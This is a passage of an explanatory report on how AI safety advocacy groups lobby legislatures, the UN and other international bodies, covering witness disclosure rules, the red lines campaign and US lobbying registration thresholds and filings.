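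So a sentence from 2023 helped start a parliamentary study more than two years later. ControlAI says its work led to the hearings. Buteau first met with a Canadian legislator in July 2025, so ControlAI may have brought the sentence to Thériault's attention, but Thériault didn't say so.

Malo Bourgon testified on 26 November for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000. MIRI helped create the field of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Bourgon said the current race would by default lead to losing control of superintelligence, and probably to human extinction. When a Conservative MP asked about a moratorium, he replied that one country slowing down alone would not stop others from building dangerous systems. He wanted governments to prepare an "off-switch", his term for the technical and legal means to restrict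 the most advanced development if they later agreed to do so.

Leahy and Gabriel Alfour followed on 1 December. Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, negotiate an international prohibition and prevent its development on Canadian soil (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2025). Four months later he repeated the first two recommendations to a Senate committee but replaced the domestic ban with close monitoring and scenario planning (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

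On 2 February 2026 Krueger, Aguirre and Tegmark appeared together. They agreed about the danger but not about the remedy:

- Krueger wanted the world to stop making advanced AI chips and close the factories that produce them.
- Aguirre wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, clearer liability for developers, and support for "tool AI", meaning systems built for a specific purpose.
- Tegmark said he wasn't asking for a pause on AI at all. He wanted companies to prove that their products do more good than harm before release, as drug makers must.

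Tegmark advised starting with child safety because it was "politically salient and winnable", and adding tests for national security dangers later. That may be shrewd, but it is a judgement about campaigning, so his professorship in AI research gives it no extra weight.

Thériault told the three that a scientific consensus was becoming clearer with each sitting. The choice of witnesses makes this hard to accept. Bourgon shared his session with Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer who warned against hasty legislation and said he couldn't define superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour came from the same company, and all three members of the February panel considered superintelligence an extreme danger. None of these panels included an AI researcher who disputed the technical case. The Liberal MP Linda Lapointe noted that the committee had heard only one woman on the subject.

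Time was also short. A Conservative MP, Gabriel Hardy, asked Alfour whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others didn't. This is one of the main objections to a ban, and the chair gave him 20 seconds to answer. Alfour had begun to say that no country could control a superintelligence when his time ran out.

When Leahy testified to the Senate committee in April, its chair called his opening "quite a sobering introduction". Senator Paula Simons said she didn't believe in the "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and put her questions to the other witness. Leahy also said that few experts thought superintelligence was more than ten years away, but he cited no survey. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Many researchers have probably shortened their forecasts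 since, but senators had no way to check how many.

### Who chooses witnesses, and what they must disclose

In Canada, the parties on a committee propose witnesses and the committee agrees on a list. Members of the public can also ask to appear. An advocacy group or a company can therefore suggest its own people to a friendly MP and encourage sympathetic researchers to ask to appear. In the US Congress, the chair's staff choose most of the witnesses and the minority party usually picks at least one. A chair who wants to promote a bill can fill most of a panel with its supporters.

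Canadian committees have no general rule that witnesses must declare their funding or outside posts. The ethics committee introduced Leahy and Alfour only as executives of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Both men volunteered in their opening remarks that they also had ties to ControlAI, which Leahy advised and Alfour had helped found.

The US House of Representatives has a stricter rule, known as "Truth in Testimony". Witnesses from outside government must submit a written statement and a CV, and must disclose:

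- federal grants and contracts related to the hearing that they, or an organisation they represent, received in the past 36 months;
- contracts, grants and payments from foreign governments in the same period, if related to the hearing;
- whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

The committee must publish these disclosures within a day after the witness appears. Under this rule, Leahy would have had to declare his advisory role at ControlAI. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees.

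The House rule requires witnesses to disclose government money but not private money. This is a large gap for hearings on AI, because private donors and companies finance most of the people likely to testify. A witness from an AI safety group doesn't have to name the foundation that provides most of the group's budget, even if the foundation is foreign. A professor doesn't have to report a research grant from an AI company.

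### California's expert working group

Governments can also appoint experts to write a report, which gives the experts months rather than minutes to offer their advice. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, he announced that three academic leaders would help the state develop rules for frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

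Supporters of the vetoed bill had reason to be suspicious. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 the month before. She had also co-founded World Labs, an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents. The governor who had just rejected the bill also chose the people who would advise on its replacement.

The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released its final report in June. It took no position on any particular bill, but it wrote that evidence that AI models could contribute to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control had grown even since the March draft. It recommended independent assessment of models, as well as the measures that later went into SB 53.

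The findings of Newsom's expert panel were more useful to AI safety groups than another list of sympathetic signatories, because nobody could accuse the groups of picking the panel's members. When Newsom signed SB 53, he could say that it followed his own experts' advice, although the law lacked the mandatory audits that would have put the panel's support for independent assessment into practice.

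## How do the groups reach the United Nations and other international bodies?

A ban on superintelligence in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to build it, so ControlAI and PauseAI need an international agreement to get what they want. Groups with more modest aims also work internationally, especially when a bill stalls at home. They can try to persuade other officials at a United Nations (UN) meeting or an AI summit, and can quote any text governments agree on there when they lobby their own legislators.

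### How a non-binding text can return home

Most international texts on AI are not legally binding, but governments sometimes turn them into law. At a UN meeting in July 2026, an adviser to the Japanese government said that Japan had based its AI law on principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, according to the unofficial transcript in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*.

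At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading frontier AI companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable in a model. The next year, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Companies would struggle to call such a duty unworkable after promising much the same thing.

This argument persuades only legislators who respect the forum. When the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the American representative said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. A group that quotes the panel to a Republican senator may hurt its case.

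International talks can also give a government a reason to delay domestic legislation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put an international agreement ahead of a British AI bill, so advocates who praise his diplomacy may be helping him postpone the law they want.

### Ways into the UN

Non-profits can apply for consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), and more than 6,000 have it. An applicant must work on subjects that ECOSOC deals with, have existed for at least two years, and have a democratically adopted constitution. It must also tell a committee of 19 governments who its donors are and how much they gave. The committee then recommends whether ECOSOC should accept the applicant. Any of the 19 can delay an application by asking more questions, and some human rights groups have waited for years.

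Groups with consultative status get passes to UN buildings and can attend ECOSOC's public meetings, submit written statements and sometimes speak. A specialised AI group would probably receive "special" status, which lets it submit statements of up to 500 words to the council. It would have to report on its UN work every four years, and ECOSOC can suspend groups that don't.

Consultative status doesn't give a group a seat in the General Assembly, where governments negotiate many of the texts that matter for AI. Outsiders have to persuade diplomats or publish advice that diplomats might use. For example, Morse (2025), a researcher at Oxford, updated a white paper on the planned scientific panel to take account of the draft resolution states were discussing.

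The UN also invites written submissions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took part in a joint submission on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence* includes an FLI email address and lists Google's DeepMind and the OECD among the participants.

Side events let groups meet diplomats who are already in town. On 6 July 2026, while governments were discussing AI elsewhere in Geneva, the Red Cross federation and others hosted the launch of a proposed compact on extreme AI risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) lists speakers including Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines, and the head of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments.

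A government can also put a campaigner on its own delegation, as Canada did during the landmine negotiations of the 1990s. The campaigner can then attend meetings that are closed to non-profits, but has to work within the government's position. There is no documented case of a campaigner from an AI safety advocacy group joining a government delegation in the UN's talks on AI.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

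The groups' most ambitious appeal to the UN is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Two AI governance non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no country would allow, and to enforce them robustly.

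More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, up from about 200 people and 50 organisations at the launch. Encode, PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety signed as organisations. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, signed as an individual, as did Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese AI company Z.ai and two Beijing research institutes also signed, which helps the campaign answer the objection that China would never take part.

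The organisers give examples of possible red lines, such as letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons or copy themselves without permission, but don't ask signatories to endorse any particular one. This made the call easier to sign, as with the 2023 extinction statement. It also leaves the hardest part to governments, because a ban on self-copying systems means little until someone defines the behaviour and a test for it.

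The organisers say they engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. They say the same six areas of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, came up "independently" at every workshop. But the participants had all come to the same campaign's workshops on red lines, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments in general would accept.

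In their account of progress since the campaign's launch, the organisers also count Pope Francis among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international rules. Francis called for a treaty on AI in December 2023, but he died five months before the launch.

Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. The organisers had suggested several steps towards it, including an outcome document from the UN's July 2026 meeting in Geneva.

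### What happened at the Global Dialogue

That meeting was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day forum that the General Assembly created in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Non-governmental participants needed accreditation, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity (CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*).

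The UN consulted for six months before the Global Dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Both advocates and companies took part in the consultation. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, asked for agreed definitions of red lines. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".

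The UN also planned for a government and an outside organisation to co-chair each thematic session. For the safety session, it chose Costa Rica and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, used its speaking turn to call for red lines that all countries help to define. Such turns last only a few minutes, so the larger benefit of attending may be the conversations outside the room.

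Supporters of red lines had some success in Geneva. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, had asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcome. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines one of his four priorities in his address, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. But UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* does not list red lines among the four areas of convergence that the co-chairs identified. Those areas cover AI's promise for development, gaps between countries, human rights including the protection of children, and international cooperation.

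The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may matter more than the one in 2026, whose co-chairs only had to summarise the discussion. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires the 2027 co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Advocates will have to win over governments well before the session, because two days will be too short to negotiate a new text.

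### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members write an annual report on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, and may not prescribe policy. Anyone could apply during an open call in autumn 2025, so an advocacy group could encourage a sympathetic researcher to apply. It could also ask a government to nominate one. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country or institution, and the General Assembly appointed them.

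An earlier draft of the resolution would have let an independent committee choose the members of the Scientific Panel on AI. States would have elected half the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest (CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). The final procedure gave the Secretary-General more control, and the American representative complained that the selection wasn't transparent.

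In March 2026 the panel elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Both had signed the red lines call, whose organisers hope the panel will publish a brief on red lines. Readers of such a brief should know that the co-chairs had already taken a position. Their election doesn't show that the groups arranged it, since the panel's members chose the co-chairs and both are famous.

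The rules on conflicts of interest became stricter during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft in UN (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the final resolution requires full disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. It does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. According to UN press coverage, Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments and objected that Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank. Published disclosures would help other countries judge such objections.

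In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that the panel's first report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of interest from individual members. They criticise these omissions and point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she doesn't oppose the idea.

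Germany, for example, helps fund the panel and has also promised money to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but an itemised declaration would let readers see the connection without having to piece it together.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel gave so much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they don't doubt anyone's integrity. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings, which addresses the fear of interference by UN officials but doesn't explain how the members chose their priorities.

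### The OECD, the AI summits and the Safety Report

Civil society groups take part in the OECD's work on digital policy through a formal advisory council, CSISAC. Business and trade unions have their own advisory bodies. A non-profit can join CSISAC or offer a specialist to the OECD's network of AI experts. This work is slow and technical, but it can influence national laws, such as Japan's.

AI summits have no permanent rules of access, because each host decides whom to invite. Britain invited FLI to the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and published a list of the organisations attending. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, FLI addressed recommendations to President Emmanuel Macron (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign that summit's declaration. The red lines organisers hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at the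 New Delhi summit in February 2026. They held a workshop there but report no endorsement.

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on the risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it, and he published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*). A second followed in 2026. Around 30 countries, the European Union and the UN nominated members to its advisory panel (*30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*), which gives the report some official standing, although it binds no government.

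Advocates can cite the Safety Report as evidence that doesn't come from a campaign, but the report is not entirely separate from campaigners. The 2026 edition recognised red lines as an emerging concept, which the organisers of the red lines call count as progress. Its chair, Bengio, and its scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, had both signed that call. Many other researchers contributed, and the concept is real enough to deserve a mention, but the mention is not independent confirmation that governments should adopt red lines.

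### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Burnham told his party's conference in autumn 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to develop a "new global code" for AI. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

There is no documented evidence that AI safety groups helped write the plan. Like their demands, it includes incident reports and outside checks, but these also appear in existing laws and bills, so officials could have taken them from elsewhere. The groups had certainly helped bring the subject to the government's attention, though the government had rejected the ban on superintelligence that parliamentarians requested in September.

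Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks this overstates English law. A developer who copies protected works risks a civil suit, which is different from a ban on training.

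*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out that the compact will also need the United States and China. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (enikos.gr, 2026), relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Groups that want to influence the text can lobby British officials directly or work through the Civil 20, the forum for non-profits that usually accompanies a G20 presidency.

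### What international bodies disclose

None of these bodies keeps a lobbying register or publishes a full list of its officials' meetings with outside groups.

| Body | Published about outside participants | Published about money |
|---|---|---|
| ECOSOC | Groups with consultative status and their four-yearly reports | No general list of the groups' donors |
| Global Dialogue | Video of the sessions and unofficial transcripts | Donations to the Dialogue, which the resolution says donors should make public |
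| Scientific panel | Members' names, but no declarations of interest in its first report | Names of funders, without amounts |
| OECD | Its official advisory bodies | Member countries' budget contributions |
| AI summits | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
| International AI Safety Report | Contributors, advisory panel and procedures | Britain's role in commissioning it |

A group or company can therefore lobby diplomats in New York or Geneva for years without reporting to the UN whom it met or what it asked for. The fullest public record of the red lines campaign's contacts with diplomats comes from its organisers, who name only some of the governments involved.

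The OECD has advised its members since 2010 to make lobbying transparent, but it has no register of people who lobby the OECD itself. Such a register would be practical, since the European Union has one. The World Health Organization, a UN agency, also publishes a register of the non-profits, companies and foundations it works with, including information about their funding.

### Are wealthy northern groups over-represented?

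Travelling to Geneva, preparing submissions and keeping staff near the UN all cost money, which favours groups from rich countries. After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too little say. They asked the UN to help participants, especially those from the Global South, get visas (Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026)). Participants at a 180-person meeting in Geneva the next day wanted a safety system that "does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West", according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

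Pakistan's delegate made a similar point about governments, telling the Dialogue that a few states and companies set the standards for safe AI, so other countries receive standards that are "exported rather than shared".

Few figures are available to test the objection. One of the Dialogue's session chairs cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance, but this estimate covers states rather than advocacy groups. The host of a separate UN-linked AI meeting in 2025 said that 76 per cent of attendees came from developing countries (Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025)). Attendance figures don't show who spoke or drafted the texts, and no published count breaks down the Dialogue's 1,000 organisations by region and budget.

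The groups can reply that a catastrophe would also affect poorer countries, and that organisations in the Global South want red lines too. The Global South Alliance's submission supports them, and the signatories of the red lines call include organisations from Bangladesh, Nepal, Nigeria and the Gambia. FLI also has a project with MAP-AI, a programme based partly in India. Former Irish president Mary Robinson praised the programme at a side event as an example of wider participation (G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1*).

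But the organisations don't all mean the same thing by red lines. The Global South Alliance defines them by risks to human rights, democracy and social well-being. The five coalitions want to prohibit or suspend biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. An agreement limited to catastrophic risks would satisfy many AI safety groups but leave out much of what their southern allies asked for.

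## When must a group register as a lobbyist in the United States, and what do the filings show?

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires an organisation to register with Congress once it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than a modest sum on lobbying in a quarter. The act defines "lobbyist" more narrowly than most people would, so a group can testify, publish reports and help constituents email their senators without employing anyone who fits the definition.

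### The tests for registration

A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a "covered official", on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, rules, programmes or nominations. It can concern a bill that nobody has introduced yet. A group that lobbies for itself counts as its own client.

According to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), covered officials in Congress include members and the people who work for members, committees and leaders. In the executive branch, covered officials are the president and vice president, White House staff, political appointees and senior military officers. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a group could discuss testing standards all year with career scientists at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre without making a lobbying contact.

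An employee becomes a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact or taking a job that involves doing so. Two phone calls to different offices on the same day meet this threshold. The Clerk also presumes that conversations with the same official on different days are separate contacts.

The employee must also spend at least 20 per cent of their working time on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Lobbying activities include the contacts themselves, preparation for them, and coordination with other lobbyists. Background research counts if, at the time, the researcher intended it for use in contacts. A briefing note written for a Senate aide therefore counts from the first draft, but a paper written for publication doesn't count even if a colleague later gives it to that aide.

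Even then, the organisation is exempt if its total lobbying expenses don't exceed $16,000 in a quarter and it doesn't expect them to. For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a particular client. These figures took effect on 1 January 2025 and replaced $14,000 and $3,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). They rise with inflation every four years, so the next change is due in January 2029. Copies of the act may show older amounts, such as the $2,500 for firms in Justia's *Sec. 1603*.

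A single full-time lobbyist usually costs more than $16,000 a quarter, so the 20 per cent test decides most cases. That test can leave substantial lobbying unregistered. In one of the Clerk's examples, two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 per cent but makes no contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it earns. An advocacy group could also legally avoid registering by spreading its meetings among five employees who each spend less than 20 per cent of their time on lobbying.

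A group that meets all the tests must register within 45 days of hiring someone to make more than one contact or of an employee making a second contact, whichever comes first. It files the registration electronically after getting an ID number and password from the Secretary of the Senate, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025), a guide for non-profits.

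After that, the group reports within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It lists the issues it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, its lobbyists and its estimated spending. By 30 January and 30 July each year, the group and each of its lobbyists must also report their political contributions.

### What doesn't count as a contact

The LDA has a long list of exceptions. These matter most to AI safety groups:

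- testimony to a congressional committee, including written statements for the hearing record;
- speeches, articles, reports and other material that anyone can get;
- written answers to an official's request for specific information;
- replies to a published call for comments, such as the CAIS Action Fund's recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan;
- requests for a meeting or for news of a bill's progress, if the caller doesn't try to influence the official;
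- service on a federal advisory committee.

An open letter to senators arguably falls under the exception for public material, while the same letter sent privately is a contact.

Time spent on an exempt communication can still count as lobbying activity. A call to arrange a meeting isn't a lobbying contact, but the Clerk counts the time spent on it as lobbying activity if the caller goes on to lobby at the meeting. The same applies to testimony that supports a lobbying effort.

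Grassroots campaigns fall outside the LDA because they address the public rather than officials. The LDA's own definitions therefore didn't require Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) to report the cost of its Massachusetts advertisements against preemption. The same rule applies to a technology company's advertisements against regulation.

### A worked case

Take an invented 501(c)(4) organisation called Steady Hand, which wants Congress to require outside audits of frontier models.

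Steady Hand's policy director costs $45,000 a quarter in salary and benefits and spends 25 per cent of her time on lobbying. On 2 March she meets a senator's aide, and on 9 March she emails a member of the House to ask for support. She is a lobbyist because she has made more than one contact and spends more than 20 per cent of her time lobbying. But her lobbying time costs only $11,250, so if Steady Hand had no other lobbying expenses, it would not have to register.

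Steady Hand also spends $3,000 on an assistant's time preparing for the director's meetings and $2,500 on travel and office costs, which brings the total to $16,750, over the threshold. If the director's job didn't originally involve lobbying, the 45 days run from her second contact, and Steady Hand must register by 23 April. If Steady Hand hired her to lobby, they run from the day she was hired.

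Steady Hand's researcher testifies once before a House committee. His testimony isn't a lobbying contact, and he has made none, so the group doesn't list him as a lobbyist. The cost of his time doesn't count toward the group's lobbying total if he wrote the testimony only for the hearing, but some of it does if he wrote it partly for the director to use in her meetings.

Steady Hand also spends $300,000 asking voters, through advertisements and an email tool, to tell Congress to pass an audit bill. The LDA doesn't define this as lobbying, so the group would report $16,750, rounded to $20,000 on the form, although it spent more than $316,000 trying to influence Congress.

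The reported figure could also be much higher, because the LDA lets some organisations calculate their expenses with definitions from the tax code, which include appeals to the public and lobbying of state governments. According to the Clerk of the House, a group that chooses this method can't leave those costs out. Two groups with identical activities can therefore report totals that differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a reader has to check which method each group marked on its filing before comparing them.

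### The separate limit on charities

A 501(c)(3) charity must also follow lobbying rules that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. Neither Congress nor the IRS has set a numerical threshold for "substantial", so a cautious charity might lobby much less than the law allows.

Most charities can replace this vague standard with a fixed ceiling by filing a short form. Section 501(h) of the tax code sets the ceiling as a share of what the charity spends on its charitable purposes. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the calculation is:

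- 20 per cent of the first $500,000, or $100,000
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000, or $75,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000, or $50,000
- 5 per cent of the remaining $500,000, or $25,000

The total is $250,000, of which the charity may spend no more than a quarter, $62,500, on grassroots lobbying. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million.

If Steady Hand were a charity of this size, its policy director's lobbying, at $16,750 a quarter or $67,000 a year, would be within the limits. But its email campaign would exceed the grassroots limit by $237,500, and the charity would owe a 25 per cent tax on the excess, or $59,375. A charity that normally spends more than one and a half times either limit, measured over four years, can lose its tax exemption.

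As a 501(c)(4), Steady Hand faces no such ceiling and can run the same campaign every year.

A charity could also keep the campaign but stop mentioning the audit bill, because under the tax rules an appeal to the public counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation. The limit therefore gives charities a reason to be vague with the public about what they want.

### Three groups on the federal register

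The CAIS Action Fund registered as its own client effective 11 September 2023, less than four months after its sister charity published the statement on extinction risk. It reports lobbying by its own staff. Its registration describes it as a non-profit with a social welfare purpose that engages in social advocacy. AI appears only in the organisation's name, so someone searching these descriptions for groups working on AI would miss it.

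In September 2025, the month California's governor signed SB 53, Encode hired an outside firm in Washington, theGROUP DC.

The most detailed example comes from a less well-known group, the AI Policy Network, a 501(c)(4) incorporated in Delaware. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among its issues. The ID number on the form belongs to the network, which is both the registrant and the client. Jeffrey Starr signed the report on 20 April, the filing deadline.

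The form divides lobbying into broad areas, and the network reported on four:

- **Defence.** It lists two bills, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act and the AI Guardrails Act, and the monitoring of foreign work on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks).
- **Trade.** It lists seven bills. Six deal with export controls, among them the Chip Security Act, and the seventh with AI's effects on jobs.
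- **Budget.** It lists money for research on AI alignment and control, and legal status and funding for CAISI, the government's AI testing office.
- **Science.** It lists five bills, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would test advanced models.

The phrase about superintelligence appears under every heading except the budget, but none of the 14 bills would ban superintelligence. Most would tighten controls on chip exports, fund tests or protect employees who report dangers. The network describes the risk in alarming terms, but many senators could accept its requests without believing in the risk.

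The network names the same six lobbyists for every area, and all six used to work in Congress. Chris Stewart, the co-founder of Public First Action, represented Utah there as a Republican for ten years. Carrie Adams worked for Democrats including Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer. Ethan Saxon was deputy chief of staff to Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act with Josh Hawley. The LDA requires lobbyists to disclose senior government and congressional jobs from the previous 20 years. This is probably the most useful part of the form because it shows which offices a lobbyist is likely to know well, though not whether the lobbyist contacted them.

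In its *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter, signed on 15 July, the network added the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill and an AI Incident Reporting Act. It also added a second former congressman, Drew Ferguson of Georgia. It didn't name the draft Great American AI Act of 4 June, but the entry "issues related to artificial intelligence policy" could cover it. A reader therefore can't tell whether the network lobbied on the most important frontier AI proposal of the quarter.

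### The risk of counting money twice

The AI Policy Network also hired a lobbying firm, Skyline Capitol. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows that it took the network on from 15 April 2025 and lists Stewart, Clay White and Liam Anderson as its lobbyists. The network's own reports list the same three people. The Clerk's guidance tells organisations to list only their in-house lobbyists, because outside firms report their own. Unless the network also employs the three directly, it has listed too many people.

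An organisation with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in the spending total it reports. The firms report the same payments as income, so adding the two figures together counts that money twice.

Legis1, a website that tracks Congress, reports that the network spent $124,000 on in-house lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 and $349,000 in the year to that point, "across six filings". The network had been registered for only two quarters, so the six filings probably include some of Skyline's, and the real total may be lower. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* puts the total for Skyline's four filings at $130,000.

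Filers also differ in how much they reveal about their aims. The Center for AI Policy, another non-profit, reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025 and a total of $483,720 since late 2023, according to Legis1. In seven of the eight filings that Legis1 describes, the center stated its issue with the same sentence about reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and it mentioned a bill in only one of the eight. The AI Policy Network listed 14 bills in a single quarter, and Congress accepted both kinds of filing.

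The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, linked to the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, disclosed even less. Legis1 found two reports for the second quarter of 2026, neither of which gave any detail on the subject of the lobbying. Both list $110,000, the same lobbying firm and the same four lobbyists, so they may cover the same money. Coefficient Giving funds work on many causes besides AI, so these sums can't fairly count as AI safety lobbying.

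### What the filings leave out

Lobbyists don't have to give the date of a meeting or the name of the person they met on the quarterly form. The AI Policy Network only had to state that it lobbied the Senate and the House. A group that met one junior aide in each chamber would give the same answer as a group that briefed 200 offices.

Filers don't have to state their position on a bill. The AI Policy Network's support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act is easy to guess from its mission, but a large company's aim in listing the same bill is much less clear, since it may have asked for a weaker version, a delay or a clause that hurts a competitor. The form also has no place for draft text that a lobbyist gave to an office.

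The filings also omit most donors. A registrant must name any affiliated organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and actively helps plan, supervise or control that lobbying. The Clerk does not count donating alone as active participation, so a foundation could pay for nearly all of a group's lobbying without being named.

The form has a line for foreign entities with an interest in the lobbying, and some groups have separate duties under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The half-yearly reports cover lobbyists' political donations and list any political committees they set up or control. That list should include the super PACs that Stewart co-founded.

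A legislator can find out a little more by asking. If an official asks during a conversation, the lobbyist must say whether he or she is registered, who the client is and whether the client is foreign, but the public doesn't get the answer.

### How the groups compare with the AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

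POGO's total may be too high. A 23 per cent rise to $7.5 million implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the second-quarter figures for the same three companies in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may have added the outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count some money twice. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the total, if POGO counted every quarter the same way.

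The table gives the most recent figure available for each organisation. The periods differ, so it shows only the rough scale.

| Organisation | Quarter | Reported spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Third, 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Google | Second, 2026 | $3.57 million | Axios |
| Anthropic | Second, 2026 | $1.97 million | The Next Web |
| Nvidia | Second, 2026 | $1.25 million | The Next Web |
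| OpenAI | Second, 2026 | $1.2 million | The Next Web |
| ARI | Third, 2024 | $230,000 | ARI's own filing |
| AI Policy Network | Third, 2025 | $124,000 | Legis1 |
| Center for AI Policy | First, 2025 | $77,591 | Legis1 |

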